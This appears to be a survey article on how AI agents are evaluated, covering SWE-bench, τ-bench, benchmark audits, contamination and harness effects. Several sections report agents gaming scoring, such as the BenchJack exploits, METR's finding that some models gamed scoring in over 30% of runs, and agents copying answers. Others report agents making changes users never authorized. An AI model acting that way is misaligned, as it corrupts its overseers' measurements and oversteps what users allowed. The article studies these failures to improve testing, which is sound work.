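# Public Benchmarks, Sanitized Product Tasks and Boundary Tests in the Evaluation of AI Agents

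## What an agent test measures and why its two aims conflict

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps by using tools, such as a shell, a browser or a company database. Because an agent can edit files and change records, the people who build or buy one want to know whether it stays within its permissions as well as how often it finishes a job. To find out, they score it on test tasks. Many of these tasks come from public benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method that anyone can run. Companies also build tests from product tasks, which are tasks users gave to a deployed agent, usually after removing private data. Neither kind of task puts much pressure on an agent to exceed its permissions, so researchers have written separate test suites in which an attacker, a faulty tool or a missing permission creates that pressure.

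An agent test measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, context and permissions and carries out the actions it chooses. The test supplies a task with defined inputs and success criteria, an environment (the files, databases or websites that the agent can read and change), and a verifier, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent did the task.

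### Two tasks from request to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a coding benchmark built from the public history of 12 popular Python projects. On GitHub, where these projects keep their code, users report bugs or request features in issues, and developers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept 2,294. The maintainers had accepted each of these, and each resolved an issue and included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

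For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the developer's fix, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and remove. It never sees the developer's tests. The verifier adds those tests to a clean copy of the old code, applies the agent's patch and runs them. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the developer's change and passed after it, check whether the patch fixes the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, check whether the patch breaks something else. The agent has solved the task only if all of these tests pass. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

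The score is the percentage of tasks solved, and a patch that fixes most of a bug counts the same as no patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) reports that the official evaluation service still gave no partial credit in 2026. In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version with tests that people had vetted by hand, Anthropic reports a rise from 40% to more than 80% within a year.

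Customer service has no test files, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used a database instead. Their retail environment holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change records, and it talks to a customer whose part a second language model plays from a script. One script describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. (She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".)

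A good run goes roughly like this. The agent finds Davis's account from her name and postcode, reads the order, and sees in the policy that a customer may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. It tells her that the return gives her back $54.04 and that the exchange would save $41.64. She picks the return, and the agent makes a single change to the database: water bottle returned, refund to her credit card. The verifier then compares the final database with the one correct final database, and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The reward is the product of these checks,

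$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a failure on either gives 0. The wording of the conversation makes no other difference. An agent that announces a refund and never issues it scores nothing, because the refund is missing from the records.

### Comparability, representativeness and the task mix

Someone choosing between two agents needs comparable scores, so that a difference reflects the agents and not the test conditions. In the first SWE-bench results, the 2023 models did not browse the code themselves; a search program picked the files they saw. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks that way, and 4.80% of the same tasks when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the developer's fix had edited. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for scientific research agents, describes a similar problem with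 literature search. Without a shared document collection, nobody can tell whether the winning agent is more capable or only has access to a better library.

Someone deploying an agent needs a test with high representativeness, which is how closely the tested tasks and conditions match those of a specific use. The use must be specified because the same benchmark can suit a team that maintains a Python library and be nearly useless to an airline's help desk. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines poor representativeness as a mismatch between the probability distribution of situations from which the benchmark draws its tasks and the distribution the agent meets in deployment. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) borrows two questions from psychological testing: whether the test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score, and whether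 the score predicts performance in deployment.

Part of the mismatch is simple arithmetic. Sort the tasks into kinds, say bug fixes and everything else. Let $p_k$ be the agent's success rate on tasks of kind $k$, and let $w_k$ be the share of such tasks in the test, so that the shares add up to 1. The benchmark score is then

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

The success rates depend on the agent. The shares, which make up the task mix, depend on whoever assembled the test.

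In an invented example, agent A completes 80% of bug fixes and 40% of other requests, while agent B completes 70% of bug fixes and 60% of other requests.

| Share of bug fixes | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69 |
| 30% | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 | 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 60 = 63 |

Agent A leads by 7 points on a test that consists mostly of bug fixes and trails by 11 when bug fixes are 30% of the work, although neither agent has become better or worse at any task. The two agents tie at about 67 when bug fixes make up two thirds of the tasks, and A leads above that share.

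In real results too, the ranking of two models can depend on how the domains are weighted. In the τ-bench experiments, mistral-large solved 30.7% of retail tasks and 22.4% of airline tasks, while mixtral-8x22b, from the same developer, solved 17.7% and 31.6%. Yao and colleagues weight the two domains equally, which puts mistral-large ahead by 26.6 to 24.7. Weighting by the number of tasks (115 retail, 50 airline) would widen that lead to about six points. But mixtral-8x22b would lead for a company where less than about 41% of requests are retail. With only 50 airline tasks, the gap in that domain is four or five tasks and could be partly luck. More tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but the ranking would still depend on the weights whenever each model leads in one domain.

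The mix of tasks in SWE-bench is mostly a by-product of how the researchers collected them. Of the 2,294 tasks, the web frameworks Django and Flask account for 850 and 11 respectively, because many more of Django's pull requests passed the filters. A company that has measured its own task mix can correct for this with the method Qi and colleagues describe, which weights each scenario in proportion to how often it occurs in deployment. The weighted average then estimates the agent's average performance in deployment. Giving extra weight to rare scenarios with serious consequences produces a measure of risk instead, which is also useful. But reweighting can't correct for differences between the benchmark's tasks and the company's own, and an agent's success rate on bug fixes in Django may differ from its success rate on bug fixes in a bank's old payment system.

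### Why one test rarely serves both aims

Bragg and colleagues want both tasks that reflect real product use and a standard, reproducible set of tools. Combining them is hard because much of what makes a task good for comparing agents also makes it less like a real request.

Comparing agents works best when the tasks stay fixed, every tester uses the same ones, and outsiders can inspect them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise benchmark makers to freeze the environment at release and to avoid live websites. Jimenez and colleagues copied the 12 code repositories their tasks drew on so that later edits by the owners could not ruin a task. Inspection matters because auditors have found faults in many public verifiers.

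Real requests change from month to month. To keep literature search repeatable, AstaBench hides every paper published after a cutoff date, which is 1 June 2025 for its paper-finding tasks. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but working scientists often most want last month's papers. Fixed public tasks can also lead to contamination, which means that the tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. Jimenez and colleagues suggest adding issues that are newer than the model. This keeps the answers out of the training data, but scores on the new set are no longer directly comparable with scores on the old one.

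Privacy is another obstacle. A refund request contains a name, an address and a purchase history, and it makes sense only alongside one company's order database, refund rules and access controls. Bragg and colleagues note that technology companies typically guard their usage data. In their comparison, which favours their own test suite, AstaBench, none of the ten other suites drew on product use. They could see what real users asked because their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, runs a research assistant called Asta. Even so, they credit AstaBench with only partial coverage of product use, through its literature tasks.

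τ-bench gets around the privacy problem with its scripted customer, and gains repeatability as well. Nobody can replay a real conversation with a second agent and expect the customer to react in the same way, whereas a language model can play Mei Davis a thousand times. But the actor matters. Caban describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates moved by up to 9 percentage points with the choice of simulating model. The simulations also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately hard ones.

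### Sanitization and runtime boundaries

Sanitization is one way to bring private requests into a test. It means removing, replacing or rebuilding the private details in a product task so that a company may use or share it. But the task often depends on those details. Suppose that Mei Davis were a real customer. If the company deletes her postcode from the conversation, the agent can no longer look her up by name and postcode. If it replaces the postcode there but not in the database, the lookup fails too. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) warn in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a Microsoft paper, that privacy transformations can remove context that a realistic evaluation needs. Sanitizing a task may therefore lose some of the representativeness that made it worth having, and how much is lost depends on the method.

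A runtime boundary is a limit on what the agent may read, change, send or spend, and software enforces it while the agent runs. An instruction is text that the agent should follow but that software does not enforce. τ-bench contains both. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not on the customer's account, the tool enforces a boundary by returning an error and leaving the database unchanged. The airline's baggage allowance is only an instruction, because the policy states how many free bags each class of passenger gets but the agent itself enters the number of bags to charge for.

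A high task score can hide a breach of either kind of limit. In another invented case, a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for the $140 she paid. The agent finds the right order, refunds the right amount and closes the ticket. However, the company lets the agent refund at most $100 without human approval and requires an identity check, which the agent skipped. A verifier that checks only the records finds a processed refund and a resolved ticket, and gives full marks for a refund the agent had no authority to make. Catching this requires a separate check on the agent's conduct. A sample refund test from Anthropic includes one, which searches the tool calls for an identity check and an amount of at most $100. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in τ-bench, where an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still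 earn the full reward.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of how often agents reach the user's goal but also make changes the user didn't authorize. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks comes with a list of the changes the user authorized, and a program compares this list with the changes the agent made. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal also included an unauthorized change. Some of these runs involved ambiguous requests, for which the agent should have asked a question and the goal check was empty. Without them, the figure falls to 4.1%. The differences between models are probably more useful than either average. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal almost equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

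Other studies report much higher numbers, mostly because they count more things as violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) classes about 27% of GPT-5's successes on τ-bench as corrupt, under a definition that also covers how well the agent answered the customer's questions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One violation it describes is writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the test's rules but would lose a company little or no money.

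Checking the agent's conduct doesn't test the boundary. Suppose the agent in the refund case had verified the customer's identity and sent the request to a human for approval. Its log would show no violations, but nobody would know whether the payment system would have blocked a $140 refund, because the agent never tried to make one. They also wouldn't know whether a sentence hidden in the customer's email could have led it to try. To find out, a tester has to cause the attempt. In an attack suite, someone tries to make the agent do something its user did not authorize. In a failure suite, the problem is a tool error, a crash or a denied permission rather than an attacker.

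## Audits of public benchmarks

A benchmark audit examines the test instead of the agent. Auditors compare each task's description with its verifier, deliberately submit empty or wrong answers, and re-judge runs that the verifier has already scored. Since 2025 they have audited many of the best-known agent benchmarks and found faults in most of them. These faults can cause a verifier to reject correct work or to credit work that no agent did.

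### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025, after reviewing 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. Its first condition, task validity, is that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. A task fails this condition if an agent can solve it through a shortcut, or if nobody can solve it because a website has moved. The second condition, outcome validity, is that the verifier gives a pass if and only if the agent did the task. A test suite that passes a wrong patch fails this condition, as does a text comparison that rejects a right answer because it is worded unexpectedly. The checklist also covers reporting, such as whether the makers of a benchmark disclose its known weaknesses.

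They applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, including SWE-bench and τ-bench. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The reporting for eight did not mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design.

The sizes of the errors matter more than these counts, and they vary widely. WebArena, a test of web browsing, overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. KernelBench, which asks for code that runs on graphics processors, overstated it by about 31 percentage points, because its tests varied the numbers fed to the code but not their arrangement in memory. OSWorld, a test of desktop use, understated one agent's score on its browser tasks by 28 points, because live websites had changed since its release and broken 13 of the 46 tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without finishing any job,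 because it had access to the files used for grading.

The best-known finding concerns τ-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that sends empty replies does the same, and these tasks require no particular answer in the conversation, so both factors of the reward equal 1. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

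The 38% is a baseline, like the score from guessing on a multiple-choice exam. An agent that scores 50% on the airline tasks might have passed every refusal task and fewer than a fifth of the tasks that require a change. The database comparison itself seems sound. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that replaying a successful τ-bench run with one database entry altered lowered the score from 1 to 0. In the same experiment, an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

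Auditors also found ordinary mistakes in the airline tasks. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions of the airline's policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that without the flawed tasks, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of five attempts, averaged over the models, rises from 20.8% to 40.0%. The flawed tasks had lowered the score because an agent cannot reliably match a wrong answer key.

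Outsiders and the benchmark's makers have since repaired much of this. *SABER* (2025) corrected contradictory booking policies and ambiguous instructions, such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer with several cards. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, included fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others in τ³-Bench, which it released in March 2026. EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a guide to running that version, reports more than 75 task fixes.

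The refusal tasks are harder to repair, because an airline needs an agent that refuses. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that τ²-bench contains many of them, and that outcome checks and checks of the agent's behaviour give different results on exactly these tasks. A better verifier would also check that the agent read the booking and told the customer no.

### SWE-bench Verified

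OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

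OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was narrow tests, which require a detail that a correct solution does not need. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The issue never mentions the name, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things the task did not request. In one case, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests check all three although the task describes only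 one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. Unfair tests are most likely to turn up among such tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500, but this is a minimum because OpenAI did not examine the other 362 in the same way. Those tasks may also have the opposite fault, tests too weak to catch a wrong patch, which an audit of failures would rarely reveal. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct patch, and they report that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

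If 16% of the tasks reject most correct solutions, an agent that solves every issue properly will score about 84%. The leading models were already close to that. To score higher, a model has to guess what the tests check for or have memorized it.

OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had relied on memory to solve some tasks. The model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

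OpenAI then tested for contamination directly. For each task, it gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns to elicit what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized about the task. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developer's fix, including the exact condition it added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and its solution. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and OpenAI reviewed the published cases by hand.

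This is convincing evidence that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how much memory raised their scores. OpenAI writes that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't give the size of that effect or the share of tasks affected. A model that can recite a patch might also have been able to write it without having seen it.

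OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro for now because it found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. The decision seems right for comparing leading models, where a gap of two or three points could come from faulty tests or contamination. Flawed tasks alone can't explain a 40-point gap between an old model and a new one, though contamination could account for part of it.

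### How an agent can score without doing the task

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to score highly on benchmarks without solving any tasks. They built BenchJack, a coding agent that reads a benchmark's evaluation code, lists its weaknesses and writes a program to exploit them. The program had to go through the benchmark's official entry point and could use only information and actions available to an agent under test.

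The researchers ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, and its programs obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, where the score stayed below 90%. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, which they sorted into eight classes. The table shows how many benchmarks had each class as a main weakness. Four of the ten benchmarks appear in two rows.

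| Class of flaw | Benchmarks with this main weakness |
|---|---|
| The agent and the verifier share an environment | 4 |
| The verifier trusts output that the agent can alter | 4 |
| The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| The verifier runs code or data that the agent controls | 2 |
| The verifier matches text too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring logic has gaps | 1 |
| The agent's text can influence a model acting as judge | 0 |
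| The agent has more permissions than it needs | 0 |

Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected every task, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is.

Wang and colleagues also used a second coding agent to patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack usually found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable after the first patch. Their weakness is in how the agent and the verifier are connected, so fixing it requires a redesign.

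While BenchJack shows what an agent could do, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines records of what agents did in 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. The paper defines a benchmark as having protocol validity when an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. It classifies a run as misleading if the run earned credit through a shortcut that the benchmark had left open. Opening a hidden file without using it did not count, but an empty submission that received full marks did, even though the agent had not tried to cheat.

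The shortcuts fell into five groups: public answers, hidden files or data, predictable patterns in how a program generated the tasks, feedback that revealed the target, and faults in the scoring. The share of passing runs that were misleading differed sharply between benchmarks. It was 67.0% (331 of 494) on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and 66.7% (24 of 36) on AutoLab, which includes system optimization tasks. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five of the audited sets of runs contained no misleading runs. For SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and three others, the researchers looked only at runs that already seemed suspicious, so the percentages for those five can't be used to estimate how common misleading runs are.

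On Frontier Science, the agents had mostly found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. One AutoLab task asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order, and the agent submitted a published design known to be optimal. It is debatable whether this is a fault. An engineer with the same assignment would look up the answer too, and an employer would be pleased. Shao and colleagues object to how the score is interpreted, not to the agent's conduct. Readers take the score as evidence that an agent can derive a solution, when in these cases it measures whether the agent can find one. How bad the 67% is therefore depends on which ability the reader cares about.

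They measure the distortion as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score obtained with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was between 0.447 and 1.00 in the five cases where they had both scores. The smallest was on Frontier Science, where runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The largest was the empty submission, which went from full marks to none once the verifier checked that there was something to grade. Two of the five cases came from another team's work on a benchmark under construction, and one from a test that Shao and colleagues had built themselves. They show how large the distortion can get, and an average over ordinary runs would probably be much smaller.

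The language model GPT-5.5 did most of the judging. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, so the count of copying cases for that benchmark is more likely too low than too high.

Comparing the two studies suggests that agents seldom used the most powerful exploits. BenchJack beat SWE-bench Verified by interfering with the reported test results. Shao and colleagues examined 106 suspicious SWE-bench Verified runs and found 23 that were misleading, all involving publicly available answers. But most of their runs used one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and other models have behaved worse. Wang and colleagues cite tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of runs. They also describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that got about a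 quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the project's history. Anyone relying on a score therefore needs to check the logs for that model.

### Verifiers that misjudge honest work

A benchmark can also mark a run as a failure when the agent did the task. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) rejudged 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, using the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. All five benchmarks test agents that operate websites or desktop programs. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' labels.

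They found that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were wrong verdicts. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
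| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Each benchmark's errors follow from how it checks its tasks. WebArena relies partly on matching text, and it marked an agent as failing even though the agent had correctly listed the five posts it was asked to find. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one ran into a search engine error and then a test to keep out bots. One OSWorld task asks about the battery of a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena checks specific fields in business records, and the auditors found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but that is too few runs to rule them out.

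The effect on a score is smaller than 15.3%, because the percentage applies only to failures. For an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, correcting the 10.7% of failures in which the verifier rejected good work would add about four points. But Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they can't estimate how many passes were wrong. WebArena's verifier made both kinds of error. It rejected correct lists in their sample, and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepted answers padded with irrelevant material, and even empty replies when the right answer was "N/A". These errors partly cancel in the average, but they can still raise some agents' scores and lower others'.

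Newer benchmarks have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that counted a fault only when the official verifier gave the wrong result on an actual answer. The audit confirmed defects in 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the correct patch with one piece removed. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as its judge, and on 72 of 500 tasks the judge gave different verdicts on identical input. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the software that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

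### The case for open tasks

Outsiders found nearly all of these faults, which they could do because the tasks and verifiers were public. Terminal-Bench is probably the best example. Before releasing version 2.0, its makers had people and language models review it and tried to exploit it themselves. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026) credits user reports for many of the repairs and traces 11 of them to work by one company, Z.AI.

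Buchanan and colleagues found 12 tasks that had broken because a software package or website changed after the benchmark's release. In 16 tasks the instructions and the verifier disagreed, and in eight the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight (some tasks had more than one fault). Agents had been producing valid solutions to several of these tasks before the repairs. Once the team had repaired the tasks, pass rates on five of them rose from at most 15% to above 50%.

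A company's private test may have just as many faults, but nobody outside the company can find and report them. Four of the five sets in which Shao and colleagues found no misleading runs were internal suites, and the lead author works at Tencent. The result is plausible because private tasks have no published solutions for an agent to find. But other researchers can't repeat the audit on those suites, whereas they can on SWE-bench or τ-bench.

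One drawback of openness is that it made the SWE-bench solutions available to every company that collects training data. Openness is also slow to expose flaws. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after the benchmark's release, and developers reported scores on the flawed tasks throughout that period.

### Remedies and their cost

Some faults are easy to catch before release. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) checked that a reference solution earns full marks and that an agent that declares itself finished at once does not. The second check would have exposed the fault in τ-bench's refusal tasks. *AGIBenchmark* also used 147 deliberately faulty solutions, each of which must fail on the exact point it gets wrong. For tasks that every agent fails, *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) recommends publishing evidence that a solution exists and that the verifier works before anyone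 calls the task difficult. This becomes more important as agents improve, because broken tasks make up a growing share of those that remain unsolved.

The simplest way to fix a benchmark after release is to delete the bad tasks. Princeton did this in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Having fewer tasks makes scores less precise. For an agent that passes half of its tasks, the standard error rises from about 7 percentage points to about 10, so only large differences between agents can still be detected. The deleted tasks may also have covered situations that the remaining ones don't.

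Regularly adding new tasks avoids contamination, but testers must then run older models on the new set before they can compare scores. This costs money and is possible only if those models are still available. Shao and colleagues point out that new tasks can also repeat old faults if the benchmark leaves the same shortcut open.

Another option is to keep the tasks secret. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) published three of its 21 tasks and held back the other 18, which researchers can request and companies can license. The published copies contain canary strings, unique pieces of text that let a developer find the tasks in its training data and remove them. Canary strings work only if developers look for them. Secret tasks can stay the same for years, which makes it easier to compare results over time, but outsiders can't spot a test like the one for `get_annotation`. OpenAI favours privately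 written tasks graded by trained reviewers, but concedes that this approach takes a lot of resources.

Keeping the verifier and the answers out of the agent's reach during the run is enough to fix many of the flaws that BenchJack exploited, and both can stay public. This doesn't change the tasks, so the scores of agents that did not cheat should barely move.

Repairing tasks changes scores, so Buchanan and colleagues want every release to have a version number and a public list of changes. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release in the τ-bench series changed how retail tasks are scored and edited some tasks without giving them new identifiers. Two papers can therefore report results under the same task number but for different versions of the task. The old and new releases also share a package name, so a tester can't install both in one software environment.

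Buchanan and colleagues measured what a new version does to comparisons by running 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. No agent moved by more than three places, but individual scores shifted by up to 12 points. The line that best fits the results is

$$S_{2.1} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times S_{2.0},$$

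so an agent with 60% on the old version should get about 64.5% on the new one. This works reasonably well for the group and badly for some of its members. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the line, and the two weakest agents got lower scores on the repaired tasks than on the originals. The formula can't safely convert an old score for any particular agent, and a company that wants to compare this year's agent with last year's has to run both on the same version.

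## Experiments that change the harness or repeat the run

A comparison between two agents can be unfair even when both run the same version of a benchmark. One may have a harness that suits its model better, a computer with more memory, or better luck. Researchers have measured these effects by changing one part of the test at a time or by repeating it unchanged.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

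In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because four or more of the models had been tested with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

The researchers built one program that launches every agent, records its model calls and costs, and passes its work to the benchmark's verifier. (They call this program the "harness" and the harness around each model a "scaffold.") This standardized the test procedure, so they could deliberately vary the harness around the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published computations, a harness built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the specialized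 harness won 11 of 12. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

The best harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, Claude models scored higher with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models with the SeeAct harness. Testing Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, while testing GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their scores were only two points apart. Because both the model and the harness differed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the extra cost.

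Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the logs and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, but a score of zero doesn't distinguish this from a harmless failure. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway.

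Some of the faults were in the harnesses. AssistantBench requires agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the harness required them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the verifier treated the explanation as an answer. One of τ-bench's official harnesses gave the model worked examples from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped that harness from their analysis.

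### Crossing models with harnesses

*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. An interaction means that a harness suits some models better than others. To measure it, researchers have to run every model with every harness, preferably several times.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with four general-purpose harnesses. They matched the tool permissions, resource budgets and stopping conditions, kept each harness's own prompts and working methods, and ran every task four times. The table gives the average percentage of 45 SWE-bench tasks solved.

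| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

MiniMax M3 leads DeepSeek V4 Flash by about 31 points with OpenCode but trails it by about six with Codex CLI. The six-point gap is only two or three tasks out of 45 and could be luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain the loss of a 31-point lead.

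MiniMax M3 sometimes scores higher with a harness other than OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs, it scored 87.0 with Codex CLI and 21.0 with OpenCode.

The reasons for such gaps are often unclear. On ClawMark, a set of multi-day office tasks, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 with OpenCode and about 12 with Codex CLI or Pi CLI, although nearly all the runs with those two harnesses ended normally. In the logs, Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes reasoned about what to do next and then sent neither an action nor a message. This fault occurred in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs and none of the OpenCode runs. But runs with the fault scored less than 1.3 points below runs without it, so it explains little of the gap.

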